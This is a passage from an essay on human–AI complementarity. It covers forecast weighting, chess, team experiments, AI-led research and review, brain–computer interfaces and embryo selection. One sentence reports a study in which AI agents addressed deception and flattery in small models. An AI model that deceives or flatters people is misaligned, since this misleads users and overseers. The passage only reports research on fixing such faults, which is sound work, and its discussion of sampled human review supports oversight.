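and the AI's estimate should get the rest. When the human is the less accurate of the two, w is positive only if r is less than a/h. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that combining two unbiased forecasts, with weights between 0 and 1, reduces the average squared error exactly when this condition holds.

Take a human whose errors are three times as large as the AI's, so h = 3 and a = 1. The human deserves positive weight only if r is below one-third. At r = 0.2, the best weight is 0.4/8.8, or about 4.5%, and it cuts the error variance (the average squared error) by about 2%. At r = 0.4, the human's view adds nothing when given positive weight. A human whose errors are only 1.2 times as large as the AI's is in a much better position:

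| Correlation of errors | Human's errors 1.2 times the AI's | Human's errors 3 times the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% weight, variance falls 41% | 10% weight, variance falls 10% |
| 0.2 | 39% weight, variance falls 29% | 4.5% weight, variance falls 2% |
| 0.4 | 35% weight, variance falls 18% | no positive weight helps |

Small gains are also easy to lose. With h = 3 and r = 0.2, giving the human more than about 9% of the weight makes the team less accurate than the AI alone, and splitting the weight equally makes the error variance 2.8 times that of the AI alone. So a much weaker partner helps only if the team knows quite precisely how little weight to give the human.

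Above the threshold, the mathematically best weight for the human's estimate is negative, which means moving the combined answer slightly away from it. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) warns that anyone who uses a negative weight needs an accurate figure for the correlation. A team without that figure would do better to ignore the human's estimate.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a team than a stronger one who repeats what the team already has. This gives people some advantage over another AI as a second opinion. The mathematician Najib Idrissi asks two or three other models to find the faults in a model's proof, then reads it himself. He doesn't count agreement between models as confirmation, because their errors are not independent (*YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*,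 2026). But language models learned from human writing, so their errors may not be independent of people's either.

### Decisions and overrides

A human and an AI can't take a weighted average of their answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) instead sorts cases by whether the human, the AI and the final decision were right. If the team always accepts an answer both agree on, it beats the AI only when the human's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor who corrects four of its ten mistakes but wrongly overrules six of its correct answers lowers the team's total to 88, while one who corrects three and wrongly overrules one raises it to 92.

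Better AI makes it harder for a human partner to add something, because it leaves fewer mistakes to correct and can discourage people from looking for them. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a "dominance trap", in which people make fewer of the corrections the team needs when the AI has a strong advantage over them.

People also misjudge how much an AI's advice adds to what they know. A doctor who has read a blood test may count it twice if the AI's recommendation also takes it into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of this double counting. When the person and the AI draw on mostly different information, the two do best together until the AI becomes good enough to work alone. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one is a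 useful partner, and an even stronger one should replace the person. With a large overlap, the AI is never a useful partner. In all three cases, the AI eventually does better alone unless people get better at using its advice. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions, but the model explains why partnership could be useful for a long time in some fields and only briefly, or never, in others.

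### Human–computer chess

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a chess match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

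In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. Teams of people and computers did better than the strongest computers playing alone, including Hydra, a machine built for chess. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov attributes their win to their skill at directing the computers to examine the right positions deeply, and concludes that a good working method mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine.

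The amateurs' own opinions about chess moves deserved hardly any weight beside a grandmaster's, so the formula for combining estimates would not have predicted their win. They contributed by deciding which positions were worth more computing time, while the computers judged the positions. People may therefore remain better at managing machines that outperform them at a task, at least for a while.

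In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use any program. Nearly all games between its strongest players now end in draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a human partner can improve almost nothing in the play of a program that rarely makes a losing mistake. The human contribution has become so small that it seldom affects the score, though these results don't prove that it is zero, because the championships don't include programs playing alone for comparison.

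### Experiments on human–AI teams

Researchers have also tested human–AI teams on many tasks other than chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

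The average combines two opposite results: people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments with the same design, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people alone with 55%, and people advised by the AI with 69%. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%.

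In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the weaker people may still have had something to add, despite the losses. A person might notice things in a hotel review that the AI misses and still lower the team's score by overruling the AI at the wrong times.

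Few of those experiments used the chatbots that people work with now, so the results could be out of date. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely different set of 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and people audited only 30 papers at each step. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which tends to describe models that are old by the time it is published.

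How people and AI divide the work seems to matter. Teams did better by both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, as the freestyle winners did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test in further experiments, because the studies that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Many experiments also gave people no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them which answers were right. Teams that got this feedback did somewhat better. When the AI explained its answers, teams tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone if people also got feedback, and to fall short if they did not. Explanations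 may make people trust the AI more unless they can find out how often it is wrong. The evidence for this difference is tentative, but it suggests that the averages understate what practised teams could do.

Some recent experiments do find that people and AI perform better together than either does alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Pairing each model with a person also greatly reduced the difference between GPT-4o and a much weaker model, much as using computers had reduced Kasparov's advantage over Topalov. The people in this experiment might have less to add to a model from late 2026.

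Adding a person does not always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament in predicting how new ventures would turn out. Combining the best human expert's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone, and neither did any other pairing of a person with a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so the result might have been different if the people and models had talked to each other. In contrast, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier work by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and models beat groups made up only of people or only of models. The models were individually more accurate but resembled one another, while the people were more varied, so their errors were more likely to cancel out.

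### Forecasting when the two sides are level

Forecasting questions about real events make a fair test, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the professionals gave 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20.

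That was their average in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. Four professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so using more bots did not mean better forecasts.

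Other comparisons agree that the two sides are close, but not on who leads. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put AI level with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable because teams usually do better than individuals. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on standard questions. He is less sure how well it does on others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

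When two forecasters are equally accurate, the formula gives each half the weight, and combining them helps whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the error variance by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 5%. So mixed forecasting teams should have done well in 2026. The Metaculus tournament can't confirm this, because it hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and scores the two teams separately. People may also fail to get the benefit. In a small pilot on the prediction market Polymarket, most people working with a model either deferred to it or used it to confirm what they already thought. Only a minority reasoned with it in a way that made the pair more accurate.

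The opportunity may also not last long. The professionals' lead over the bots fell from 20 points to about one in roughly a year. If the bots go on to lead by 20 points, forecasting will look more like chess.

### AI that builds AI

People's role in developing AI most directly affects whether they will shape what comes next. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites an October securities filing and reports that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line.

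Writing code is only part of research, and Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put that share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised all of this work. The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and "led" is hard to define, so the rise is more informative than the exact figure. Even if the true August share were half as large, it would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

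When one stage of a job becomes much faster, the slower stages limit how much faster the whole job gets. Suppose a feature takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI cuts the writing to ten minutes, the whole job takes two hours and ten minutes, so output rises less than fivefold although writing is 48 times faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This suggests that review had not collapsed, though faults that nobody noticed would not have led to reversals.

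Across a wider range of software, AI has increased coding much more than it has increased finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Review may be holding releases back, and so could testing, deciding what to build and finding people who want it.

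Human review is worth the delay only if it catches mistakes that an AI reviewer would miss. Otherwise a company under pressure from competitors has every reason to remove it. Idrissi gives a reason to keep at least some human review. Even if an AI made fewer mistakes than people, nobody would know that it was still reliable after an update or on a new subject unless somebody kept checking. Idrissi therefore wants continuing independent audits, both to find errors and to maintain the evidence for trusting the AI.

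Judging which research is worth doing may be a stronger human contribution. AI systems already do well when someone has defined the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found in *TASTE* that models were poor at choosing the better of two proposals for safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) found in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

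With 92 pairs, random guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. It does suggest that their research judgement has not improved along with their other abilities. However, the test measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal worked. A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them, and only carrying out both proposals in each pair could show who was right. Still, the result fits Epoch AI's observation that recent models had trouble telling which of their findings mattered.

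### Choosing, judging and approving

The roles that people still hold in AI development are close to the ones Licklider gave them. People choose the aims, judge work that has no automatic score, and approve what the machines have done. Licklider also expected people to form hypotheses, but AI already does some of that.

All three remaining roles could depend on people being more skilled than AI, which may not last. In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) accept that complementarity has this weakness, so they don't consider it a secure long-term basis for human involvement. For example, an AI might propose a recipe for a new food and people might taste it, but a machine could one day taste as well as people do or find another way to predict the flavour. They offer two other reasons for people to stay involved. Some participation is valuable in itself, as when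 a student works through a proof in order to learn or a doctor has to answer for a treatment. In other tasks, people find out what they want only by taking part.

Somebody who asks an AI to design a kitchen may begin by caring equally about cost and quality. After seeing several designs that cost about the same, they may decide that quality matters more. Their final aim took shape only as they saw the designs, so even a more capable AI could not have identified it at the start. Fourati and colleagues call this "target emergence", and argue that it gives people a part in such work however capable AI becomes.

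This is a good reason for an AI to consult people about kitchens, and about larger matters such as what a city or a health service should be like. It is a weaker guarantee that people will always be needed, because an AI that knew someone well enough might predict how they would react to each design and skip to the one they would have chosen. The person might object that a predicted choice is not their choice, but that objection rests on the value of taking part, which is the other reason to involve people. Target emergence also requires people to understand the proposals well enough to react to them. Anyone can notice a window in the wrong place on a kitchen plan, but few people could look at two research programmes in an unfamiliar kind of physics and discover which one they cared about.

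### Authority without understanding

A simpler reply to the loss of skill is that partnership need not depend on skill. The owner of a house tells the architect what to build without knowing how to calculate the load on a beam. Elected ministers direct scientists and generals who know far more than they do. They have this authority because the work serves the aims of the owner or the voters. People could likewise keep authority over AI systems that surpass them at everything, as long as the systems work for them. Research on complementarity often assumes a similar arrangement. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes settings in which the AI gives advice and people remain accountable for the final decision.

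The reply shows that a lack of skill doesn't make human authority illegitimate. Whether that authority amounts to real participation depends on what the person can understand about the choice. The owner of the house doesn't need to follow the architect's calculations, because the consequences are familiar things, such as the number of bedrooms, the price and the view. The owner can also move in and see whether the house is as promised, or hire a second architect. Many decisions about superhuman technology could be like this. A patient could choose between a treatment that adds five years of life with some pain and one that adds three without it, even if no human understood how either worked.

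Authority means little when a person cannot understand how the options differ. Somebody who picks one of two sealed envelopes determines what happens next, but their values have no influence on the result. A committee that chose between two AI-designed research programmes using summaries it could not assess would be in nearly the same position, and whoever wrote the summaries would have much of the real influence. The committee could ask a rival AI to criticise the summaries, which might expose false claims, but members would still not know which programme served their aims unless the criticism was in terms they understood.

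Approval can also become meaningless when there are too many items to review, even if each is easy to understand. If AI agents submit 1,000 proposals a day, one person working eight hours has 29 seconds for each. If that person instead picks 48 at random, they can spend ten minutes on each and examine them properly. If ten of the 1,000 have a serious fault, the chance of finding at least one is about 39% on the first day and about 91% over five days, assuming the reviewer recognises every fault they see. Sampling would soon reveal that the agents were producing bad proposals, and the reviewer could then stop the work, but it could still miss any particular bad proposal. People can therefore supervise much more than they can read, provided that they understand what they sample and that one undetected mistake is not a disaster.

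Having authority over an AI's work also gives people only some of what they get from taking part in it. A mathematician could decide which problems an AI should work on and approve its results without gaining the understanding that drew them to the subject.

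## Brain–computer interfaces and the proposal to merge with AI

Some technologists want people to join with AI instead of supervising it from outside. A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer, or passes signals from a computer into the brain. Surgeons have so far implanted BCIs mainly in people with paralysis, who use them to move a cursor or to speak. Supporters of what they call "the merge" hope that later devices will connect healthy people to AI so closely that the person and the machine form a single mind.

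### The case for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of merging with AI. In 2005, he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). He has since said that intelligence will "expand a millionfold" by 2045, according to R&D World. He expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers elsewhere.

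Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, partly so that people could keep up with AI. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, he said the problem was "mostly about the bandwidth", meaning the speed of the connection between a brain and a computer. He was most concerned about output, because people take in pictures quickly but can send information only by speaking or moving their fingers.

Sam Altman (2025), who runs OpenAI, suggests that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might exist by about 2035, and that some people will then choose to "plug in". In a blog post, *The Merge* (2017), he argued that merging had already begun, since phones direct what people do and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that it could continue through electrodes, or that people could become "really close friends with a chatbot". His main argument for merging was that people and machines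 will fight if both want to be the dominant species, so it would be better for them to belong to one team. Hudson (2017) replied that this assumes the machines will want to bring people along.

Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, which announced $252 million in funding from OpenAI and others in January 2026. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans And Machines*, another founder, Alex Blania, says that people need a way to use very capable AI "to be more creative and understand things better". Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Hyperdimensional's essay *Humanity's Next Leap* also expresses doubt that people can keep their "collective grasp on the world" without some fusion with machines.

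As a way to close the capability gap, the proposal depends on four premises:

1. People fall behind AI partly because information moves too slowly between them and computers.
2. An implant could make that connection much faster.
3. With a fast enough connection, the AI would become part of the person.
4. The person would then share the AI's abilities, and would rise with it as it improved.

### From electrodes to words

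Most of today's implants record from parts of the brain that control movement. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile of Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, describes how a surgeon removed a circle of his skull in January 2024 so that a robot could sew very fine threads into his motor cortex. An accident had paralysed Arbaugh from the neck down, but neurons in his motor cortex still fire when he tries to move. Electrodes on the threads detect the neurons' electrical signals, and software turns the pattern into cursor movements.

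Speech implants work in a similar way. The fullest account comes from Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. Their participant is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that has paralysed him and left his speech very hard to understand. When he tries to speak, the system goes through four steps:

1. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record neurons in the area that controls the muscles used in speech.
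2. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each of the basic sounds of English.
3. A language model combines those estimates with its knowledge of which words tend to occur together, and picks the likeliest sequence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
4. The words appear on a screen, and a computer can read them aloud in a copy of the voice he had before his illness.

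The system relies heavily on its language model, which uses context to choose between words the network can't distinguish. If he has just asked for air conditioning, for example, the model will usually choose "hot" over "pot". But this means the system depends on his saying something fairly predictable in words that already exist.

The implant therefore detects attempts to speak, not thoughts in general. Implants may come to detect imagined speech too. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, reports that its first participant's brain showed distinct patterns when she attempted speech and when she only imagined it. But a device that decoded her inner voice would still transmit sentences.

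### How fast the implants are

Few people have implanted BCIs. The Debrief put the worldwide total at fewer than 100 when Neuralink had seven participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 by January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026) gives the latest figure, 26 in June, but takes it from a social media post.

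Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. In the test described in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, one square in a grid lights up and the participant has to move the cursor there and click. On a 14-by-14 grid, the usual formula adds about 7.6 bits for each correct choice and subtracts the same amount for each wrong one. Card and colleagues' participant averaged 2.9 bits per second, which on that grid would mean one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives rates of 1.4 to 3.7 bits per second for three people in a 2017 study. One Neuralink participant has passed 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North, while able-bodied people with a mouse reach 8 to 10.

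Speech has improved just as quickly. 江流川's *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (2026) compares Neuralink's latest result with those of university teams. In 2023 a Stanford group reached 62 words per minute but got almost a quarter of the words wrong, and a group in San Francisco reached 78. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a slower alternative, in which people try to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) gives the figures Neuralink released on 28 October.

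| Implant | Task | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | Attempted speech | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues | Copying sentences, with voice | 31 | Under 1% |
| Card and colleagues | Copying sentences silently | 50 | 3.5% |
| Finger typing | Attempted keystrokes | 22 | 1.6% |
| Neuralink, October 2026 | Speech; exact task not announced | 75 | 5.8% |

Neuralink's figures come from one participant's first week, and the company has not said whether 75 was an average or a peak. Card and colleagues' results are slower but much better established. Their participant used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months, without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. He rated 53% of them exactly right and corrected another 13%. About 26% were mostly correct, and the remaining 8%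 or so were wrong.

These implants have transformed a few people's lives, but they only restore ordinary abilities. A rate of 75 words per minute is only about 6 bits per second, assuming roughly one bit per character. A healthy person can type faster than that without brain surgery.

Musk expects future implants to beat the current records "by orders of magnitude", and the hardware may well allow it. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits per second on the company's own benchmark. But that figure measures how much information the device can carry, and nobody has yet shown a person deliberately communicating at close to that rate.

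### Reading from the brain and writing to it

All the results above come from reading the brain, which lets a person send information to a computer. To understand what an AI has discovered, a person needs information to travel the other way. In Paradromics' trial, the computer's output comes as text and synthetic speech, which the participant reads and hears as anyone else would.

Writing to the brain is at a much earlier stage. Neuralink's Blindsight implant would electrically stimulate the visual cortex of blind people to produce artificial vision. Radar Digital's *Neuralink presents Blindsight implant to restore vision* reported on 3 December 2026 that the first human implant was still to come. If it works, recipients will probably see patterns of bright dots at first. That would be a major medical advance, but sighted people already get far more detailed images through their eyes.

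Merge Labs wants to read and change activity across most of the brain without inserting devices into it. Electrodes reach only a few millimetres deep and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of tissue, and the company hopes to add proteins to neurons that would make their activity detectable with ultrasound. Ultrasound might also change that activity. Core Memory points out that most of this technology does not exist in usable form. The proteins would presumably require a gene therapy, and no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

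### Whether the connection is the bottleneck

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom questioned the first premise. The human retina can transmit nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. The slow step is making sense of the information. A person can see a whole page of text in a fraction of a second but needs more than a minute to read it, and perhaps a week to understand it if it contains a difficult proof. Sending the page directly to the visual cortex would speed up only the seeing.

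Musk's concern about output avoids part of this objection, because speaking and typing are slower than seeing. But faster output would shorten only the time spent on output. Someone who spends an hour working with an AI might type for ten minutes and read and think for the other fifty. If an implant made the typing instantaneous, the work would still take fifty minutes, only 1.2 times as fast as before.

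The cursor records provide a rough test of whether people's hands or their brains limit their speed. If the hands were the limit, a good implant should let people easily beat mouse users. So far the best recipient has only matched them, at about 10 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister found across many human tasks. Present implants record from very few neurons, so a better one might still be faster than a mouse. But the memory champions in Zheng and Meister's survey were just as slow while sitting still and studying a pack of cards, which suggests that the limit is mostly in the brain.

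Advocates have a better case when people know what they want but can't put it into words. An architect might imagine a room in a second and need an hour to draw it. If an implant could read the image, an AI could start work on it at once. This might save less time than expected, because mental images tend to be less complete than they seem. Most people who picture a tiger can't count its stripes, and the architect may settle many of the details only while drawing.

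### Sending an answer and sending understanding

An AI that had proved a theorem could send a person the conclusion in a few words. It could also send an explanation, but the person would still have to follow it, whether it came from a page or an electrode. To give the person understanding without study, the AI would have to change their brain.

Bostrom doubts that this could work like copying a file. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, whereas each brain stores complex ideas in its own way, depending on its genes, its history and chance. Two people may both know what a prime number is, but the neurons and connections involved will differ. Card and colleagues faced a simple version of this problem when they had to train their decoder on one man's brain and continually adjust it as his signals shifted.

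They could at least train it by asking him to attempt sentences they already knew, then matching the signals to the words. That method fails for an idea the person doesn't have, because there is no recording of that brain thinking it. To add such an idea, the AI would have to work out how it should connect to everything the person knows, then alter a vast number of connections without damaging the rest. Current devices have hundreds or thousands of electrodes, while a brain has about 86 billion neurons. Even the ultrasound that Merge Labs favours resolves details of about a tenth of a millimetre, and a cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons and many thousands of connections.

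The brain might do some of the translation itself. A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses in the inner ear, and many deaf adults who receive one understand speech much better after months of practice, without anyone having to know how their brains represent words. An AI could similarly send signals through an implant and leave the brain to learn what they mean. Bostrom considers this possibility too, but the learning would take time, and people can already learn from an AI through their eyes and ears.

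Using an implant only to read the brain is more modest and looks more promising. It might detect that a pupil had stopped following an argument before the pupil noticed, and an AI tutor could then go back a step. This would make good teaching more efficient, but the pupil would still have to do the learning, and a tutor might get much of the same benefit by asking questions.

### Whether the AI could be part of the person

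A well-known theory in philosophy supports the third premise. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include objects outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

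Clark and Chalmers don't count every tool as part of a mind. Otto, the man in their example, always has his notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down. They were less sure that this earlier acceptance is necessary, but it matters here because a superhuman AI would mostly supply conclusions that the person had never considered.

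If the theory is right, merging doesn't require an implant. A phone that someone always carries and trusts might already qualify, which fits Altman's claim that the merge has begun. But merging would then achieve less than its supporters hope. Otto could copy a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into his notebook and still be unable to explain it. An AI could explain it, so on the extended view Otto and the AI would understand the proof together. That may be a legitimate use of the word "understand", but it describes the arrangement people already have when they ask a chatbot, and Otto himself would understand the proof no better than before.

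### The shrinking human part

Another objection is that the human would contribute less and less to a merged system. Suppose a person and an AI do equal amounts of its thinking at first, and the amount the AI does doubles each year while the person's stays the same. After ten years, the person does less than a thousandth of the total. The pair is superhuman, but the AI would be superhuman on its own. The person would be more like Otto's notebook, which does nothing unless Otto opens it, than like Otto.

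Correspondence chess players already work closely with chess programs, and a faster connection would not give the players anything more to contribute.

Defenders of merging can reply that people are already unaware of nearly everything their own brains do, so it is normal for the conscious person to do only a small share of the work. When someone recognises a friend, the visual system does an enormous amount of processing, and the person is aware only of the result. We still say that the person recognised the friend. An AI might become another part of the person that works outside their awareness.

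This reply shows that the size of the human contribution can't settle the matter. But the visual system developed with the rest of the brain, serves no other purpose and works only as part of it, whereas an AI could run without the person, and the company that owns it could update it or switch it off. The reply is also less convincing about understanding than about ability. People recognise faces without knowing how they do it, and a merged person might likewise produce correct theorems without knowing why they are true, which would be a superhuman skill but would leave the person under the glass ceiling.

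It could also become hard to tell which thoughts came from the person. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects fast interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. Card and colleagues' language model already does this when it guesses the most likely sentence. The participant in their study can catch its mistakes because he knows what he meant to say and has time to read the result. If an AI instead completed a half-formed idea about physics, the person might have no finished thought to compare it with and could easily accept the AI's version as their own.

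### Identity and consciousness

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who tried to merge with AI might not survive. People who want to become superintelligent presumably want to enjoy the result themselves, but philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. If it depends on having the same brain, replacing too much of that brain would kill the person, even if whoever remained had the same memories. If it depends on a pattern of memories and habits, as Kurzweil believes, a large enough enhancement might change the pattern too much for the person to survive. Schneider thinks nobody should take this risk without at least considering whether they would still exist afterward.

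Schneider is also unsure whether computer chips can support consciousness. If they can't, someone who replaced the wrong parts of the brain would lose some or all of their conscious experience, perhaps while still talking normally. She suggests a test in which surgeons temporarily replace a small part of someone's brain with a chip and ask whether anything has changed. If the person reported losing some kind of experience, that would count against chips of that type. A report that nothing had changed would be weaker evidence, because if the chip perfectly imitated the missing part, the person would say this whether or not they had lost any experience.

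Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies similar doubts to humanity as a whole, arguing that even Altman's good outcome would mean the end of the human species. Altman wrote that people would design their own descendants. He contrasted a successful merge with a future in which humans are only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. A merge would be hard to distinguish from that future if the human part of the merged mind kept shrinking.

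Schneider's warnings apply most strongly to replacing parts of the brain. An implant that only adds a connection leaves the person intact, apart from the risks of surgery, but the person still thinks at the speed of a human brain. To remove that limit, engineers would have to replace or greatly alter the parts of the brain that do the thinking, which are also the parts that identity and consciousness most likely depend on.

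## Genetic enhancement and mind uploading

Two other proposals would go further than implants by changing the brain itself. Genetic enhancement would give future children more capable brains, mainly by choosing or altering embryos. Uploading would copy a person's mind to a computer, or move it there gradually, and engineers could then speed it up or redesign it. Companies already sell a weak form of genetic enhancement, but uploading a person is still far off.

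### How much embryo selection could achieve

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a great many genetic variants on a trait such as IQ. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this might raise IQ. The reasoning fits in one formula:

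expected gain = accuracy × 7.5 IQ points × expected maximum of n draws

Accuracy is the correlation between the scores and the embryos' real genetic differences in IQ, so 1 is a perfect predictor and 0 is no better than chance. The 7.5 points are the standard deviation Shulman and Bostrom assumed for siblings. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls this conservative and gives a range of 7 to 11. The last term is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws from a bell curve tends to be. For ten draws it is 1.54, so choosing among ten embryos with a perfect predictor would gain 7.5 × 1.54 = 11.5 points over choosing one at random.

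| Embryos | Expected maximum | Gain with a perfect predictor | Gain with accuracy 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.6 |

Extra embryos help less and less, and a typical IVF cycle yields only about five.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested embryo selection by randomly pairing the genomes of young Greek men, simulating the embryos each pair would produce, and scoring them for predicted IQ. The score explained 4.3% of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.21. Scores therefore had a standard deviation of about 15 × 0.21 = 3.1 points across the population, and 2.2 points among siblings, who share much of their DNA. The best of five embryos scored about 2.5 points above the average embryo, and the best of ten about 3.

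Any particular child could be very different from the expected result. In one of the study's more optimistic scenarios, parents of average IQ use a much-improved genetic score to choose the best of ten embryos. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the range that covers 95% of cases runs from 88 to 125, and about one child in four would still be below average. In data from 28 large families with grown children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was usually not the tallest, even though that score was far more accurate than the one for IQ.

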